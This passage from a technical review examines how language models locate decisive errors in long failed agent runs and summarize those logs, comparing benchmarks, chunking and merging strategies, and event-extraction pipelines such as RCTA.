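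| Scan it step by step | 5.3 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Repeatedly cut it in half | 3.4 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| ECHO (several analyses and a vote) | 13.2 | 24.7 | 18.5 |
| FALAT (traces dependencies between steps) | 2.8 | 12.5 | 14.0 |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from a sample with 40 runs from each source, while trip planning makes up 60 percent of the full collection, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. On the same sample, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found only 7.5 percent of errors by reading the whole log, so a stronger model clearly helps. RCTA, the researchers' own method, reached 24.1 percent on the full collection by retrieving likely entries first.

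In a run of 145 steps, the median length, a random guess would be exactly right 0.7 percent of the time and within five steps of the error about 7.6 percent of the time. The methods do better than that, but their answers usually point to the wrong place in the log. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the whole log, its answers were off by 43 steps on average.

In bisection, the model chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the choice within that half. One wrong choice excludes the error from the rest of the search, so even a low error rate per choice compounds. A log of 145 steps needs about seven choices. If each were right 90 percent of the time, the method would find 48 percent of errors. DeepSeek found 3.4 percent, which corresponds to being right about 62 percent of the time per choice, somewhat better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

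### How far people agree

People also find this task hard. Twenty-two computer science students labeled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. Zhang and colleagues had labels from more than one annotator for 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two annotators chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of pairs, and in 38.1 percent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. When they blamed different agents, the median gap was 42 steps.

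Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final review removed 60 unclear or poorly supported cases. But most of the runs in the main round of labeling had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed. Annotators had to support each label with original log entries, but they used model-written summaries to navigate the logs, and they may have been less likely to look for an inconspicuous error if the summaries left it out.

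A perfect score is therefore an unrealistic standard, but disagreement among annotators doesn't explain most of the models' failures. The researchers rescored each method on the 294 runs against randomly chosen individual annotations. DeepSeek's whole-log answers matched a human annotator about 8 percent of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 40 percent of the time.

The labels collected by Qi and colleagues support this conclusion. Their benchmark has 400 failed customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 86 failed software-repair runs averaging 120 steps. Three annotators labeled each run. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software repair. Differences in tasks or instructions might explain why these annotators agreed much more often than those of Zhang and colleagues.

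Models still struggled with long runs despite the better agreement. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the full logs and tried to identify the step with the decisive error. Their accuracy ranged from 41.5 to 52.5 percent on the customer-service runs, but only from 7.0 to 17.4 percent on the software runs. The best result on software was 15 of 86 runs, which TrajDebug, the researchers' own method, raised to 21.

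### Natural and injected errors

Who&When has 184 natural failures with a median length of 10 steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the five methods in the table found the exact step in 30.4 to 36.4 percent of them. These scores are much higher than those on *LongRCA Bench*, but a random guess in a ten-step run is right 10 percent of the time.

Its 2026 successor, *Who&When Pro*, avoids most of the human labeling by creating the failures. The researchers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, inject an error and let the agent continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep the run only if the injection turns success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known cause. However, an injected error can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't.

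*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that deliberately injected errors can leave traces that reveal their location. In 311 runs of a text-game agent from *Who&When Pro*, a simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately identified the injected error every time. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, identified it in 58.8 percent of runs. In all but one run, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the error, because the steps after the injection had no reasoning attached.

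Models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7 percent, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. A high score from a model trained on injected errors may therefore mean very little, while results for models without this training are less suspect.

Another collection, AFTraj, mixes both kinds of failure. These are the percentages for which three methods identified the right turn:

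| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 |

The comparison is confounded because all the coding failures were injected and most of the agentic ones were natural. Within the agentic tasks, the classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural errors, so injected errors aren't necessarily easier for a language model.

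Injected and real faults do seem to differ in kind. *DataTrace* (2026) compared faults injected into data pipelines with real incidents and found that the real ones were almost all logic mistakes with silent symptoms, much like the short copy. Many of the injected faults had obvious symptoms. GPT-5 ranked the true cause first in 70 percent of its attempts on the real incidents and 43 percent on the injected ones, but there were only ten real incidents. A benchmark of injected faults could misrepresent salience bias if too many of its errors have obvious symptoms.

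### Length and position

Accuracy was much lower for longer runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read whole logs from *LongRCA Bench*, it found the decisive step in 21.4 percent of runs with 10 to 63 steps and in 1.9 percent of those with 221 or more. But the short and long runs also differ in task, since the service runs average 55 steps and the software-repair runs 287. Accuracy within a single task, trip planning, fell from 10.1 percent in the third of logs with the least text to 1.3 percent in the third with the most. This is better evidence that long logs are harder, because the task is the same.

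If recency bias were the main cause, errors near the end should be easier to find. Zhang and colleagues grouped the runs within each task by the number of steps after the decisive error. The whole-log method found these percentages of errors, with the number of later steps in brackets:

| Task | Closest to the end | In between | Furthest from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web use | 28.6 (2–9) | 21.0 (16–33) | 4.5 (34–62) |
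| Services | 7.9 (0–17) | 40.0 (18–34) | 11.4 (35–97) |
| Trip planning | 4.8 (0–16) | 5.2 (17–87) | 3.5 (88–470) |
| Software repair | 0.0 (13–137) | 0.0 (138–234) | 4.7 (235–605) |

Only web use shows the pattern expected from recency bias. In the service runs, all six methods did best in the intermediate group. In trip planning, exact accuracy hardly changed, and the share of answers within five steps of the error rose from 10.1 to 20.1 percent as the error moved further from the end. Outside trip planning, each group has only 35 to 66 runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

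The errors also differ from group to group. A mistake in the last few steps of a trip-planning run may differ in kind from one made during the first search. The benchmark therefore shows that models have great difficulty locating decisive errors, but not that positional bias is the reason.

Distance from the end also differs from relative position, since an error 30 steps from the end is halfway through a 60-step run but 90 percent of the way through a 300-step one. Xu and Gao's results allow a rough comparison by relative position for 168 runs of an agent that works with video, also from *Who&When Pro*. The injected error was the final step in 123 of these runs, and GPT-4.1 found 68 percent of those errors and 60 percent of the other 45. An eight-point difference in such a small sample is weak evidence of a recency bias. A model with a recency bias so extreme that it always chose the final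 step would have been right in 73 percent of the runs, more often than GPT-4.1.

Naturally occurring decisive errors have no fixed place in a log. In *LongRCA Bench*, they came on average 25 percent of the way through software-repair runs and 60 percent of the way through trip-planning runs. The trip-planning runs also varied widely, with at most 16 steps after the error in about a third of them and at least 88 in another third.

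Qi and colleagues found that critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run. They suggest that agents gather information first and make their important decisions later. Their benchmark and *LongRCA Bench* both include software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so the early errors in *LongRCA Bench* need another explanation. The rule about inherited errors may provide one. In those runs, one agent diagnosed the problem and instructed another, and annotators blamed the diagnosing agent in 79 of 128 cases. Tracing a bad fix back to a bad instruction places the error earlier in the run.

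### An error mentioned among other errors

A summary can mention the decisive error without showing that it caused the failure. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs from Who&When and another benchmark. They found 381 mistakes, an average of 7.6 per run, but only one per run was decisive. Of the other 331, agents later repaired 61.9 percent, while 31.4 percent persisted to the end and 6.6 percent remained but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

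A model that notices a mistake must also find out whether the agent repaired it and whether anything depended on it. Checking for repairs helps rule out candidates for the decisive error, but about two errors per run besides the decisive one also lasted to the end. A summary that lists three unresolved problems may therefore include the decisive one without showing which it is.

Naming the responsible agent doesn't show that a model found the decisive error. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the whole log, it named the right role in 53.0 percent of the 200 sampled runs and the right step in 17.0 percent. Always naming the role that annotators blamed most often for each task would score about 54 percent on the full benchmark if the five tasks counted equally. A sentence such as "the accommodation agent made a pricing error" could therefore come from knowing which agents tend to fail.

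The evidence that a step is wrong is often elsewhere in the log. In the software runs that Qi and colleagues labeled, 73.4 percent of critical errors conflicted with the task instructions and 24.1 percent with something earlier in the run. A summary would need to connect the faulty step to the requirement or earlier result that it violates. The short copy makes this unusually easy because both row counts are on the same line.

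Exact-step scores can also be too strict for judging summaries. A summary that explained how the agents misread nightly prices would be just as useful whether it cited step 73 or step 74. The researchers didn't ask for summaries, so their results don't show how often a model would describe the right mistake but name the wrong step.

### What failed runs leave out

Every run in these benchmarks failed, so there is always a decisive error to find. In ordinary use, a summarizer also has to handle successful runs. These contain errors too, which agents repair or which never matter, and a model that presents one of them as decisive raises a false alarm.

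Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a model warns of a decisive error in 90 percent of the failed runs and 30 percent of the successful ones. It will raise 45 correct warnings and 285 false ones, so only about 14 percent of its warnings will be right. A benchmark containing only failed runs would measure the 90 percent rate but not the 30 percent rate. Readers who had checked a few false warnings might start ignoring the correct ones too.

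An F1 score can hide false alarms even within failed runs. In Aegis, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, the task is to identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. Blaming every agent earned an F1 score of 49.2, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0, because it caught most of the agents at fault. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7 percent of conversations, compared with 1.5 percent for blaming everyone.

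Xu and Gao also cite two studies that asked models whether a run had failed at all. In one, models accepted failed runs that ended in confident language, and in the other they raised many false alarms. The migration log ends with passing tests, which could lead a model to make the first mistake.

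## Splitting a log into chunks and merging the summaries

Models find the decisive error less often in long logs than in short ones, so one remedy is to split the log into chunks, have a model summarize each one, and merge the summaries. This also works for logs that exceed the context window. But each extra model call can drop or distort an event.

Researchers have compared ways of splitting text into chunks and merging the summaries on books, court records, scientific papers, news and conversations. Several working designs exist for agent logs, but there is little direct evidence about what the resulting summaries keep.

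### Two algorithms

Suppose the migration log has 200,000 tokens and a program splits its 300 steps into 20 chunks of 15. The short copy at step 140 is in chunk 10, and the passing tests at step 298 are in chunk 20.

Hierarchical merging takes the chunks and returns one summary:

1. Summarize each chunk separately (20 calls).
2. Merge neighboring summaries in groups of two or three (7 calls).
3. Merge the results in the same way until one summary remains (3 calls, then 1).

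That makes 31 calls, and those at the same level can run in parallel. Incremental updating keeps a single running summary instead:

1. Summarize the first chunk (1 call).
2. Give the model the running summary and the next chunk, and ask for an updated summary. Repeat until no chunks remain (19 calls).
3. Whenever the running summary exceeds its length limit, ask the model to shorten it (extra calls as needed).

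This takes at least 20 calls, which have to run one after another. *BooookScore* tested both methods on recent books. It needed the shortening step because the model kept adding to the running summary and rarely removed anything.

Small groups make the merging easy to follow, but *BooookScore* fits as many neighboring summaries into each merge as the context window allows. If each chunk summary had 500 tokens, all 20 would total 10,000 tokens, and a current model could merge them in one call.

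### Where to cut and what to pass on

Book summarizers often split text into chunks of a fixed length. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) follows *BooookScore* in doing so and gives 2,048 tokens as an example length. *BooookScore* also ends every chunk at a sentence boundary. *Text summarization via global structure awareness* (2026) allows cuts at either fixed lengths or natural boundaries such as chapters. It compresses the segments in parallel, rejoins them in their original order and compresses the result again to remove repetition.

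The CodeArts Model Team (2026) warns in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* that a fixed-length cut can separate an action from its result in an agent log. One chunk of the migration log might end with the copy command, and the next might begin with "9,412 of 9,870" without showing what the numbers refer to. The team's system looks for safe places to split and carries a compressed memory of each segment into the next. The system selects training data for coding agents, so the team reports gains in the agents' performance, not in the quality of summaries.

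Overlapping chunks are another way to keep neighboring entries together. *Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) uses segments of 4,096 tokens, with consecutive segments overlapping by 1,024. On a 200,000-token log, this overlap would raise the number of chunks from 49 to 65. It can keep a command and its output in the same chunk, but it doesn't help connect two related events that are 100 steps apart. Events in the shared text also get two chances to enter a summary, which could create a small positional bias at every boundary.

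*CyberEvolver* (2026), a system for cybersecurity agents, gives the model a preview of the steps just before each chunk. The preview comes from the log, not an earlier summary, so the calls can still run in parallel. Each call returns a numbered entry for every step in its chunk. Ordinary code then joins the entries by step number, inserts a placeholder for any step the model skipped, and restores the original tool output where the model marked it as important. No model rewrites the entries during the join, so nothing is lost at that stage, but the result grows with the log.

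Qi and colleagues keep three versions of every step. The most detailed has the original instruction, action and result, while the shortest has only rough progress, important names and unresolved commitments. A model can then check nearby steps in full and use shorter versions of distant ones. An unresolved commitment such as "row counts not yet checked" would be very useful in the migration, and an ordinary chunk summary could easily omit it.

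### How often the model rewrites an event

Merging and updating affect positional bias differently because they differ in how many times they rewrite an event. Two calculations illustrate this, using invented probabilities and assuming that the event is already in a summary.

If an event survives each merge with probability 0.9, three levels of merging keep it 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the time, wherever it stood in the log. If an event survives each running update with probability 0.97, its chances depend on how many chunks are still to come. An event from chunk k faces 20 − k later updates, so it survives with probability 0.97^(20 − k):

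| Event | Chunk | Survives merging | Later updates | Survives updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | 1 | 73% | 19 | 56% |
| Start of the outage | 4 | 73% | 16 | 61% |
| Short copy | 10 | 73% | 10 | 74% |
| Passing tests | 20 | 73% | 0 | 100% |

Averaged over all 20 chunks, updating keeps 76 percent of events, so with these numbers the two methods lose about the same amount. Merging spreads the loss evenly, while updating concentrates it at the start of the log. The result depends heavily on the chosen probabilities. If an event survived each update with probability 0.9 instead, an event from the first chunk would reach the final summary only 14 percent of the time.

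*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) gives a similar count for passages retrieved by a search system. Merging N passages one after another until M remain can send the same passage through the model up to N − M times. Merging pairs in parallel limits this to about log(N/M). With 20 chunks and one final summary, the maximum is 19 rewrites for sequential merging and 5 for parallel merging.

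Hierarchical merging doesn't completely remove positional bias, because the model may still neglect the middle of each chunk or the middle summaries in each merge. With small chunks, the neglected passages are at least scattered across the log rather than concentrated in one long region.

Chunking can also limit salience bias. The outage may fill the summaries of chunks 4 and 5, but it can't displace the row count from the summary of chunk 10. With the grouping above, that could happen only in the final merge, where the two events are first summarized together.

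A fixed survival probability doesn't account for what the event is. Trienes and colleagues found that a model tends to choose the same claims each time it summarizes a text, so an event that looks important will probably survive repeated merges. The outage's chance of survival might therefore be much higher than 73 percent, while the row count might be left out of even its own chunk's summary.

### Events that look harmless in their own chunk

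Suppose the agent also turns off the nightly backups at step 30 to speed up the copying, then deletes the old database at step 285. Each action is ordinary in a migration, but together they may leave the company with no way to recover the 458 missing orders.

With hierarchical merging, the call that summarizes chunk 2 can't see step 285, so its summary is unlikely to mention the backups. If it omits them, later merges can't restore them because they work only from the summaries. Incremental updating has almost the same problem, since the model must decide what to keep from chunk 2 long before it reaches the deletion in chunk 19. The survival calculations don't account for this because they treat an event's importance as fixed, when here it changes near the end of the run.

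This pattern may be common in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 agent logs of up to 200 steps and describes failures in which one early error compounds through many later steps that depend on it. Previews and running memories only partly help, because they carry information forward and the backups need information from later in the log. A second pass over the chunks, with the first summary as context, could supply that information but would take roughly twice the compute.

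Some distant information is easy to include with each chunk. Most of the critical errors in Qi and colleagues' software runs conflicted with the task instructions, and a program can put those instructions in front of every chunk, which adds a few hundred tokens per call. Errors that conflict with an earlier step in the run are harder to catch, because nobody knows in advance which earlier steps to include with which chunk.

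Min and Song measured how much of this distant information summaries retain, using casual and workplace conversations. They gave models the latest part of a conversation and a memory of everything before it, which could be 160,000 tokens long. The memory had a limit of 1,024 tokens. They then checked how often it contained the earlier facts needed to understand the latest part:

| Contents of the memory | All needed facts | Causes and other relations |
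|---|---|---|
| Running summary | 35.8% | 25.1% |
| Hierarchically merged summary | 32.1% | 16.0% |
| Most recent turns, unchanged | 41.3% | 33.8% |
| Passages found by a combined search | 54.1% | 46.1% |

Both summaries drew on the whole history, but they retained less of the important information than a memory that kept only the latest turns. They did worst on causal and logical relations, such as the link between the backups and the deletion.

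The test puts summaries at a disadvantage, though. People often refer to something said shortly before, which favors recent turns, and the search could use the latest part of the conversation as its query. The summaries had to cover everything because they were written before it was clear what would become relevant. When a finished run is summarized in chunks, this is still true of each chunk summary, but not of the final summary.

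### When the text already fits in the window

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* also tests remedies. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize sets of five or ten documents, or sections of one paper, and compared four approaches with a plain request:

- a prompt to pay special attention to the top, middle or bottom documents
- hierarchical merging, either in pairs or all at once
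- incremental updating, one document at a time
- summaries of the same documents in every possible order, which the model then combined

The focus prompts helped in part. Asking the model to focus on the middle made summaries more faithful to the middle document on ArXiv and DiverseSumm. But faithfulness to the middle document improved most with the prompt to focus on the top on PubMed, and with the prompt to focus on the bottom on DiverseSumm. Wan and colleagues say that focusing on the top or bottom improved faithfulness to those positions, but their example is that "focus top" raised the score for the *last* document in four of five datasets. The prompts may have made the model more careful in general without steering it very precisely. They are also of limited use for a failed run, because the person asking for the summary doesn't know where the decisive error is.

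The other three approaches scored below the plain prompt on every dataset. With incremental updating, some documents had no matching sentences in the summary. Wan and colleagues explain that the model either kept its existing summary, which favored the first document, or concentrated on the last one. They call this a recency bias, but their explanation also allows for a primacy bias, which the survival calculation doesn't predict. Combining summaries of reordered inputs didn't help either, and it would be impractical for long logs because five documents have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

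These results count against chunking only under the conditions tested. The inputs were far shorter than GPT-4o's limit, so there was little to gain from splitting them. The researchers note that they didn't tune the prompts rigorously. They also measured faithfulness, not coverage, so a merged summary could have included more events from the middle and still scored lower. Matching each summary sentence to a single document could also penalize a sentence that correctly combines information from two.

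*BooookScore* found a similar drop in scores on stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words. GPT-4's summaries scored 14.9 on ROUGE-L when it received the text in one piece, 13.7 with incremental updating in 512-token chunks and 13.2 with 256-token chunks. The differences are small, but they suggest that extra rewriting doesn't improve the summary of a text the model can easily process in one piece.

### Book-length texts

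*BooookScore* (2023) had to split books into chunks because its 100 books averaged 190,000 tokens and GPT-4 could take in only 8,000. Four annotators read the summaries without seeing the books and marked anything confusing. They found 840 problems in the summaries from incremental updating and 353 in those from hierarchical merging.

Annotators still preferred the level of detail in the updated summary in 83 percent of comparisons, and in the merged summary in 11 percent. Overall, they preferred the merged summary by only 54 to 44 percent. These figures don't measure coverage, because a reader who hasn't read the book can't notice when a summary leaves out an event.

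Chunk size affected updating much more than merging. An automatic score, also called BooookScore, gives the percentage of summary sentences without a coherence problem. When Claude 2's chunks grew from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, its score rose from 78.6 to 90.9 with updating but fell from 91.1 to 90.3 with merging. A 190,000-token book splits into 93 small chunks but only three large ones, so larger chunks gave the model far fewer chances to damage its running summary.

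However, the large chunks brought back positional bias. Claude 2 concentrated on the end of books and left out important material from the beginning or middle. Its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, omitted the first generation's entire story. Larger chunks reduce rewriting between calls, but the model can overlook more of the text in each one.

Later models can take in most of a book at once, which allows a fairer comparison. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, used Llama 3.1 models with context windows of 128,000 tokens. They summarized 151 sets of US court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens each, and 194 recent books, averaging about 133,000 each. One baseline received as much of the text as would fit, while the others merged summaries of 8,000-token chunks.

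Ou and Lapata also tried to stop errors from building up as the model merged summaries of summaries. Some versions gave the model sentences from the source alongside the intermediate summaries, while others replaced those summaries with source sentences. The table gives the 70-billion-parameter model's results on two measures. PRISMA compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, and AlignScore estimates how well the source supports the model's summary.

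| Method | Court, PRISMA | Court, AlignScore | Books, PRISMA | Books, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, cut to fit | 41.5 | 77.6 | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Plain merging | 48.2 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Merging with source sentences added | 49.7 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Merging source sentences only | 42.7 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |

Plain merging scored about seven points higher than a single call at matching the experts' choice of facts, on both kinds of text. Some of the gain on court documents must come from text that the single call never received. But the average book exceeded the window by only a few percent, so truncation probably doesn't explain most of the gain on books, and the model seems to have used a nearly full window poorly.

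Merging improved the selection of facts but hardly changed how well the source supported the summaries, which helps reconcile these results with those of Wan and colleagues. Adding source sentences improved both measures slightly. In a manual check of the summaries of one book, 72.7 percent of claims were correct with added sentences, 59.1 percent with plain merging and 60.0 percent with the single call. One book is too small a sample to establish the size of the difference.

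Summaries made only of source sentences worked badly for books. Ou and Lapata found that these summaries contained too much casual dialogue and scene description, because a few original passages about one event took up space that an abstract summary would have used to cover several events.

### Why splitting can beat a longer window

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses in a chunked system into three factors:

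overall fidelity = task fidelity × aggregation fidelity × model fidelity

Task fidelity is the share of the ideal score that remains if every chunk summary is as good as possible and the final step combines them perfectly. It is low when the answer depends on links between chunks, as with the backups and the deletion. Aggregation fidelity is the share of that remaining score kept when the actual model merges perfect chunk summaries. Model fidelity is the share kept after also accounting for mistakes in the actual chunk summaries. Multiplying the three gives the overall share, so with invented values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, the system keeps about 73 percent of the ideal score.

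They then prove that chunking must outperform a single model on long enough inputs if two assumptions hold. The first is that the single model's loss, defined as the negative logarithm of fidelity, grows faster than in proportion to input length. The second is that the loss per chunk stays below some limit. In their retrieval tests, accuracy dropped rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens, which fits the first assumption for GPT-4o and other models of that period. In newer models, the drop may begin at much longer inputs.

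The proof also doesn't guarantee a good summary. If each of 20 chunks adds a loss of 0.05, the total loss is 1 and the system keeps only 37 percent of the ideal score. Chunking would still score higher than a single call that kept 30 percent.

In Min and Song's newer results, three models with at most nine billion parameters received the full history of conversations longer than 64,000 tokens, and their summaries covered only 13 percent of the main points in the latest part. With a compressed memory from either summarization method, they covered over 70 percent, even though the same compression discarded distant causes.

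Xu and colleagues also show how better instructions can recover some links between chunks. If the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, asking the model for the second-smallest number in each chunk can give the wrong answer. Asking for the two smallest numbers in each chunk always preserves the right one. For a migration, the equivalent would be to ask for every row count in each chunk, including those that look normal. Such instructions work only when someone can predict what kind of fact will matter.

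### Deciding whether to split a log

A log that exceeds the context window has to be split into chunks, reduced to a selection of its original entries, or shortened in some other way. If the log fits, splitting it helps only if the chunk summaries include enough extra events to make up for those lost in merging. If three merges keep 73 percent of events, an event must be at least 1.37 times as likely to appear in its chunk summary as in a summary of the whole log. With a single merge that keeps 90 percent, the ratio falls to 1.11. Developers who split a log should therefore use as few merges as the window allows and test the chunk size on logs with known errors.

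The incomplete copy is a good candidate for chunking because a single line, "9,412 of 9,870", contains all the evidence. That line takes up a share of a 10,000-token chunk twenty times larger than its share of the full log, and a model can see that the numbers differ without reading any other step. If the command had printed only "9,412 rows copied", and the total of 9,870 had appeared at step 20, splitting the log would probably do harm. No chunk would contain both numbers, so the model could find the mismatch in the final merge only if two separate summaries had each kept an ordinary-looking number.

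## Extracting events before summarizing

If a log entry gives a total of 9,870 and another entry 120 steps later reads "9,412 rows copied", a simple program can compare them. It stores the first number until it reaches the second, so the distance between them doesn't matter. Extract-then-summarize uses this kind of program to select original log entries before a model writes anything. The model then works from a short collection of entries, in which a line from step 140 is surrounded by much less other text.

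Researchers have tested parts of this approach on agent logs, but mostly by asking a system to find an error. These tests don't show whether the finished summaries cover more of the important events.

### Choosing the entries

A pipeline for the migration log could have four stages:

1. Fixed rules mark entries such as failed calls, writes, deletions and changed counts.
2. A model reads the log in segments and proposes entries that the rules missed.
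3. A program uses the step numbers to retrieve the original text of every marked entry.
4. A model writes the summary from this text and gives a step number for each claim.

The rules differ a lot in how well they would handle the missing rows:

| Rule: select an entry if | What it selects | Missing rows |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed or printed "ERROR" | The outage and its retries | Missed, because the copy exited without an error |
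| The command deleted something | Any cleanup | Missed |
| The command wrote data | Every copy command, including step 140 | Selected, but not marked as a problem |
| The output says "X of Y" and X is smaller | Step 140 | Caught |
| Two counts for the same table differ | Both entries, however far apart | Caught, if the log contains both counts |
| No row count follows a copy | The copy that nobody checked | Caught, without needing either number |

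A program that extracts events can start by selecting failed calls, but selecting only those would build in salience bias. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* finds that the most frequent failures in long runs aren't the ones that cause the runs to fail. The program should at least collapse repeated retries into one entry with a count, so that a single outage doesn't take up most of the space.

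The "X of Y" rule would also match "page 3 of 12" and progress messages such as "5,000 of 9,870". Keeping only the last match from each command would remove most of the progress messages. A harder problem is that whoever writes the rule has to predict the wording. If the copy tool had printed "458 rows skipped", this rule would have missed it. But a rule has no positional bias, because it applies the same way to step 5 and step 140.

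Similarly, the AgentRx framework in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* treats an agent's run as a system trace to validate, instead of relying on a single model's guess about what went wrong.

The model in the second stage can find events that no rule describes, such as a decision to skip a check because it seemed unnecessary. If the two stages select 60 entries of about 200 tokens each, the model that writes the summary receives 12,000 tokens instead of 200,000. But it can't report an event that both stages missed. If the stages select 90 percent of the important events and the summary includes 80 percent of those, the summary covers 72 percent of the important events.

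### A step number for each claim

A summary from this pipeline might read:

> The copy of the orders table moved 9,412 of 9,870 rows (step 140). All tests passed (step 298), but none of them checked the row count. A search of steps 141 to 300 found no comparison of row counts. An early outage caused no damage (step 60).

A program can confirm that step 140 exists and contains both numbers. This is a weak check, because "The agent copied all 9,870 rows (step 140)" would also pass a test for matching numbers. To catch that error, a person or a model has to compare the sentence's meaning with the entry.

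The claim about the missing comparison has no step to link to, so its citation has to give a search and the range of steps searched. Links also can't show what the summary omits, since a summary could drop the row count and still have an accurate link for every sentence.

### RCTA

The most thoroughly tested system of this kind is Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), which Zhang and colleagues built for *LongRCA Bench*. It names the decisive step and the responsible agent, but doesn't write a summary for a reader. It works as follows:

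1. A model summarizes each segment of the log with the task in view and proposes steps that may have contributed to the failure.
2. An outline joins the segment summaries and collects their subgoals and any conflicts.
3. RCTA pools and ranks the proposed steps, then retrieves their original text.
4. It looks back from each candidate for an earlier instruction from one agent to another. For agents that carry out or check work, it takes the nearest instruction addressed to that agent.
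5. A model compares the instruction with what the recipient did, and decides whether the error was already in the instruction or arose later.

If a planning agent had given the instruction for the faulty copy at step 120 of the migration, RCTA would put that instruction next to step 140. The segment summaries only guide the search, and the final judgment is based on the original entries. But if a summary reduces step 140 to "copied the orders table", the step may never become a candidate. A rule that compares counts would be a useful safeguard.

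With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA's lead over ECHO, the best of the existing methods, was 24.1 to 13.2 percent overall, but it varied a lot by task:

| Task | Runs | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 128 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Terminal work | 42 | 21.4% | 26.2% |
| Trip planning | 685 | 8.9% | 18.8% |
| Services | 108 | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Web use | 177 | 26.0% | 33.3% |

The gains in terminal work and services are two and three runs, so they could easily be noise. In software repair, RCTA found 49 errors and ECHO found 10. Annotators had blamed the diagnosing agent in most of those runs, which suits a method that traces errors back to instructions.

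RCTA also did better on long logs, finding 23.6 percent of the errors in runs of 221 steps or more, compared with 1.9 percent for reading the whole log at once. The mix of tasks may explain part of the gap, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal cost.

Stronger models improved the results only a little. On the fixed sample of 200 runs, RCTA's accuracy was 27.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 percent with Kimi K3, the highest of the five models.

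### What RCTA's parts contribute

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of RCTA at a time and ran each version on the same 200 runs:

| Version | Exact step | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| Evenly spaced excerpts instead of selected entries | 22.0% | 91.5% |
| No upstream instructions | 24.5% | 97.0% |
| No comparison of instructions with execution | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| No check of the output | 26.5% | 89.0% |

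Every removal lowered accuracy, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Removing the selection of entries made the largest difference, 12 runs out of 200 (adjusted p = 0.17). The experiment therefore can't show which part is responsible for RCTA's advantage.

The most surprising result came from the version with evenly spaced excerpts, which scored 22.0 percent. On the same runs, ECHO scored between 10.0 and 20.5 percent with five different models. The comparison is rough because the settings differed, but careful selection may explain less of RCTA's success than one would expect from its design.

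Selecting entries made the model's input include the decisive step more often, but accuracy rose by less, so in some runs the model received the right entry and chose a different one.

Eighty of the runs contained explicit instructions between agents. In those runs, the two parts of the method that deal with instructions made a difference only when the decisive error was in an instruction. This is weak evidence that the method doesn't simply blame instructions more often, which should have made it do worse on the 39 runs where the error was elsewhere. The subgroups are too small to confirm this.

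### Searching the log

RCTA decides which entries to retrieve before it makes its final judgment, whereas in an active search the model decides what to read next as it learns more. *SAFARI* gives the model tools to read and search parts of a log, along with a short-term memory for its findings, so the log never has to fit in the context window. It reports a precision of 0.58 even when the error lies at five times the length of the window, beyond the reach of a method that loads the whole log. It also reports improving on earlier results by 20 percent on Who&When and, with a budget of 25,000 tokens, by 19 percent on part of TRAIL, another collection of agent logs.

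Search seems to help mainly on long logs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes Continual Search, which tests competing explanations against the log and discards those the evidence contradicts. On the two collections with the longest logs, Continual Search consistently beat having the model reconsider its first answer. On shorter logs, including those in Who&When, the first attempt had already covered most of the available evidence.

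*TRACE* (2026) reports that a single pass matched the accuracy of iterative methods with one sixteenth of the model calls. However, TRACE looks for the prompt, tool definition, skill or knowledge source that caused a failure. An agent usually has far fewer of these than a long log has steps, so the result may not carry over to extracting events from long logs.

Results on short logs are poor predictors of results on long ones. *FALAT*, which follows dependencies between steps, reports accuracy of up to 46.0 percent on the automatically generated runs in Who&When and 29.1 percent on the harder, hand-built ones. On *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang and colleagues measured 2.8 percent for FALAT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The choice of model accounts for some of this difference, since FALAT's accuracy on the 200-run sample was 2.5 percent with that model and 18.0 percent with Kimi K3.

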